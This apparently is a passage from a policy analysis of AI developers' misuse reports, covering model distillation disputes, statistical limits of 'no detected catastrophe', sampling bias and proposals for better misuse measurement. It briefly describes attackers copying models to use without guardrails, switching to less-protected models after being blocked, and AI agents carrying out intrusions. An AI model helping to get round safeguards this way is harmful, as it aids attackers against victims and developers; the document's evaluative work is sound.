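So far, misuse reports offer little evidence of attacks using copied models. The Russian hackers behind PROMPTSTEAL used Alibaba's Qwen in June 2025, which shows that attackers do use Chinese open models. But they did so almost a year before the Alibaba distillation campaign that Anthropic measured, so the answers collected in that campaign cannot have helped them. Anthropic's account of distillation includes no attack carried out with a copied model.

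### A safety threat or a business dispute

Developers lose money when a competitor cheaply copies a model that was expensive to build. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) noted that Google's February report was a self-assessment that cast the company as both victim and hero, and called Google's description of the cloning attempts as intellectual property theft "somewhat loaded". Many writers and artists would agree, since AI companies trained their models on large amounts of other people's work, often without permission.

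Google was fairly open about its commercial interest. In its announcement of the report, Google (2026) called the copying "a type of corporate espionage". Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that the copying does not typically put average users at risk and mainly endangers developers and companies that provide models. It mentioned safety only briefly, giving the example of an adversary who copies a coding model to use "in an environment without guardrails". Anthropic puts much more weight on that possibility. The two views are compatible, because Google was discussing the security of its service and Anthropic is worried about what people might later do with the copy.

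Most of what the Chinese companies collected fits a business dispute better than it fits Anthropic's safety argument. They wanted programming, reasoning and the ability to work as an agent, all skills customers pay for. Zhipu's pursuit of hacking ability is the clearest exception, and it is much better evidence for the safety argument than the 151 million exchanges are. But hacking ability also has defensive uses, and Anthropic does not say that Zhipu planned to attack anyone.

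A commercial motive is a good reason to want the test results, though it does not make the safety claim false. A good test would be to train two copies of the same student model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and compare how well each helps with dangerous tasks and how often it refuses. Comparing successive versions of Qwen would not isolate the effect of Claude's answers, because Alibaba presumably changed many other things between them. Anthropic has already done research similar to the two-copy test and could publish the scores without explaining how anyone obtained the answers.

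## Can misuse reports confirm or refute a threat model?

People who disagree about AI risk can cite the same misuse cases to support opposite conclusions, and much of their disagreement is about cases missing from the reports.

### Four ways to read the same cases

One view is that safety frameworks neglect the harms people actually suffer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced hacking and autonomous AI, and only a minority cover harms such as child sexual exploitation. The best evidence for this view comes from a Google study, *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which examined 191 cases from media reports and found that most misuse took little technical skill. The cases included child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without consent.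 The researchers did not criticise the frameworks, but they wrote that fears of sophisticated attacks had dominated public debate.

Reports of fraud are strong evidence that frameworks omitting it are incomplete, but they do little to refute the threat models those frameworks contain. Such frameworks contain no forecasts about fraud, and more scams would not make a biological attack any less likely.

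Some people think that common small harms cannot disprove a rare catastrophe. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads to systematic neglect of some risks. A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no cases to study, so a government that waits for cases may not act until the catastrophe happens. OpenAI's framework takes a similar position. But this reasoning can protect any threat model from being refuted, including a bad one. Anyone who relies on it should say in advance what would change their mind, such as a trial in which novices with a model did no better than novices without one.

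Anthropic's reports support a third view, that severe cases are rare partly because safeguards work. Anthropic found almost no misuse of its strongest models, and describes the safeguards on its frontier models as "robust enough to force researchers to use weaker" ones. Effective safeguards would explain the lack of cases, but the record would look the same if attackers had no use for the strongest models or had used them without getting caught. People's behavior after a model blocks them is better evidence. Zhipu switched from Fable to models it thought were less protected, which suggests that Fable's safeguards worked. The switch also shows that a block may only move misuse to other models.

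Companies choose which cases to report and how to frame them, and their interests can bias those choices. Yann LeCun and Daniel Card made this criticism of the GTG-1002 report. Casper and colleagues point out that companies may want to play risks down as well as exaggerate them, as the tobacco and fossil fuel industries did by calling for more evidence before anyone acted. An AI company might not report misuse that would frighten its customers. Readers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that every threat is smaller than the company claims.

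These four views are mostly compatible, and the reports' limits affect all of them. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse", so nobody can use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is. Developers also rarely see the final harm, and they miss attackers who use other models. In June 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that the reports would offer only a "brief window" into misuse, because attackers would be running models on their own machines within a year (Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*). He was partly right. Many attackers in the 2026 reports still used Claude, but Martin quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saying that attackers now combine hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

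### What three quiet years rule out

The published misuse reports cover nearly three years and contain no confirmed attempt at a catastrophe on the scale the frameworks describe. A short calculation shows how reassuring that is.

Suppose that attempts arrive independently at a constant average rate of *r* per year, and that investigators detect a share *d* of them. Over *T* years they should detect *rdT* attempts on average, and the probability that they detect none is e^(−rdT). The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

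e^(−rdT) = 0.05, so rdT = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/(dT).

If investigators detect every attempt, *d* is 1 and the limit is 3/*T*, so three years with no detected attempts are compatible with up to one attempt a year. If they detect only half of attempts, the limit rises to two a year.

| Share detected | One quiet year | Three quiet years | Ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 per year | 1 per year | 0.3 per year |
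| Half | 6 per year | 2 per year | 0.6 per year |
| One in ten | 30 per year | 10 per year | 3 per year |

Medical researchers use a version of this calculation, called the rule of three, for side effects that nobody in a drug trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. For misuse, the equivalent questions are about *d* and *T*. The figures in the table are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero.

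The share of attempts detected, *d*, is hard to estimate because it has to cover attempts on every company's models. If a developer catches 90 per cent of the attempts on its own models but receives only a third of all attempts, its *d* is 0.3. Three years without a detection at that company would be consistent with up to about 3.3 attempts a year worldwide. No developer has published an estimate of its own *d*.

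The assumption of a constant rate is also generous. If dangerous attempts become practical only with very capable models, we can learn little from the years before those models existed. For hacking, three months without a detected attempt since the release of Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, would still be consistent with up to 12 attempts a year, even if detection were perfect.

Misuse attempts can pose a serious risk even if they rarely succeed. If one attempt a year had a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year. These odds are hypothetical, but three years without such a disaster would not rule them out.

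The years without detected attempts count against some forecasts. If a forecast of ten attempts a year were correct and investigators had a 50% chance of detecting each one, the chance of detecting none in three years would be about one in three million. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expects a model rated High for biology to make terrorist attacks more frequent, but it gives no rate, so a period without detected attacks cannot refute that forecast.

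### When one case is enough

A claim that something is not yet possible is much easier to refute. One confirmed case is enough, even if a company picked it because it was unusual.

Small differences in a claim's wording can determine whether a misuse case tests it. If Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 is accurate, a single successful intrusion in that campaign would refute an August 2025 claim that no AI model could do most of the work in a real break-in. The campaign would not refute the narrower claim that models of that generation would lose track of a long attack without extensive scaffolding, because the hackers had built a scaffold.

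The case also has to be well confirmed, which is why the shortage of public evidence about GTG-1002 mattered. Later cases rely less on one company's word. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks that used AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. That is enough to refute a claim that such attacks work only on badly run small firms, but it does not show that anyone crossed Google DeepMind's original threshold for amateurs disrupting critical infrastructure, because attackers can get into a power company's network without being able to turn off the power.

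Many statements in safety frameworks are too vague for a misuse case to refute. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) compares how developers describe potential attackers. One policy describes an attacker as able as a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Investigators could compare a real attacker with that description, but other developers do not describe the attacker at all.

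*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a bolder commitment from one developer, to make a compelling case that it has overlooked no threat model that carries substantial risk. A single severe, unforeseen case would in principle show that the developer had failed, but the developer could reply that the risk was not "substantial". If that word is reserved for harms on the scale of a pandemic, even Mali's Lakana 360 surveillance platform might not qualify.

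A single case is much better evidence that a kind of misuse is possible than of how common it is. The activist behind GTG-50029 showed that one person can run a large hacking campaign with AI, but not how many people are doing this.

### How the sample changes the answer

Two studies from Google show how much the apparent pattern of misuse depends on where researchers look. In one, Marchal and colleagues collected media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They recorded each person's goal and tactics, and a case could involve several tactics. Of the 249 tactics they matched to a goal, about 27 per cent were used to manipulate opinion, 21 per cent to make money from products and services, and 18 per cent to commit fraud. Only three, or 1.2 per cent, were used for cyberattacks.

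A year later, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had recorded across more than 20 countries. Hacking made up all of this sample but only 1 per cent of the one Marchal and colleagues had collected from news reports. Journalists are likely to hear about a cloned celebrity or a finance worker tricked into sending $25 million, but they are unlikely to hear about a spy who asks a chatbot to explain an error message. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably missed covert misuse.

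The studies' shared finding is more useful than the proportions. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI was mainly giving attackers speed and scale, and Marchal and colleagues found old tricks that had become cheaper and easier. Because the two samples miss such different cases, a finding supported by both is more credible than one supported by either alone. It applies only to the models of that time, though. Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges.

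They also used real misuse to check the tests themselves, which is probably the best use of such data. They worked out typical attack sequences from the attempts and other records of attacks, then looked for the stages that had required the most time, money or skill. Existing tests concentrated on exploiting software flaws and often neglected research on targets, avoiding detection and keeping access to a network, where models also showed significant potential to help. A company can thus learn from misuse data that it is testing the wrong abilities long before it can learn whether a catastrophe is likely.

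#### Evidence from the victims' side

Firms that investigate break-ins start from the damage, so their samples do not depend on which model the attacker used. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Google's Mandiant in 2025. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Its assessment helps correct the impression left by the year's striking AI cases. GTG-1002's handful of successful intrusions would barely show up in a sample that size.

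But these firms often can't see how attackers use AI either. Intruders got in by exploiting software flaws in 32 per cent of Mandiant's cases and 31 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Investigators can often establish that from a victim's network, but they can rarely tell whether a model helped to find the flaw or write the attack. Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of the AI activity takes place on attackers' own systems, where its investigators can't directly observe it. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) says AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security vendor can prove. In one case, Sophos had clear evidence only because the attacker had left the development framework on a device it could examine.

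Agreement between reports can also be misleading when they share evidence. CGTN (2026) quotes Verizon's report as saying that AI was mainly automating techniques "defenders already know how to detect", and that attackers typically used AI for 15 different techniques. The median in Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts was similar, at 16. But Anthropic had published some of its results in Verizon's report, so the two may partly be the same evidence rather than independent support for each other.

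The samples have changed quickly since then. Daniel Miessler's public list of attacks, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), which he introduced in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), had 289 entries by 17 November. He graded the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 of them. AI carried out some of the attack itself in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16 per cent) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45 per cent). Some of that increase may come from reporters and security firms paying more attention to autonomous attacks. Only 57 entries are supported by two or more independent publishers, and Miessler warns that the list includes only attacks that people noticed and wrote up.

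Even counts from the victims' side can understate a surge in attacks. Hogg (2026) reports in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* that when one specialist called response firms for help that November, they were at capacity. A firm with no spare staff investigates the same number of cases whether attacks rise by 10 per cent or double.

### What a fairer test would need

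A random sample of banned accounts would be the most useful addition to misuse reports. Even the 832 accounts Anthropic studied were not randomly chosen. If each developer graded 500 randomly chosen banned accounts on a shared scale every year, outsiders could see what typical misuse looks like and whether it is becoming more severe. Developers also rarely report the harmless activity around the worrying cases, though Anthropic did so for its 30-day search of activity linked to state institutions.

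Developers should also estimate how much misuse they miss. They could hire testers to imitate malicious customers without telling the investigators, then publish the share of testers caught. They could also compare their cases with those found by incident responders. Suppose a developer finds 40 hacking groups that used its model in a year, responders find 30, and 10 groups are on both lists. The developer caught 10 of the responders' 30, so it probably detects about a third of such groups, which would put the total number of groups at about 120. This works only if the lists are independent. Developers and responders often exchange leads, which would increase the overlap and make detection look better than it is.

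Attackers' own machines are another promising source. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, describes prompt logs that Cisco's Talos research group collected from such machines, covering Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. No AI developer chose these cases, and the logs can show an attacker switching between companies' models. The logs presumably over-represent careless attackers, but a developer could check how many of the attackers in them it had already banned.

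To judge whether safeguards work, researchers need to know how many serious requests each model blocked and what the users did next. They also need to connect accounts to victims, which no company can do alone. Marchal and colleagues suggest pooling anonymised data on misuse, as the aviation industry does with safety information through a shared system called ASIAS. Such a system could match a banned account to a break-in without naming the customer or the victim.

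Threat models would also have to become more precise. Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking a "basket" of typical attacks, as statisticians track prices to measure inflation, and measuring how far AI reduces the cost of each. This method would have suited Google DeepMind's former threshold of a tenfold reduction in cost. A predicted fall in cost is one of the few forecasts that non-catastrophic attacks could test.
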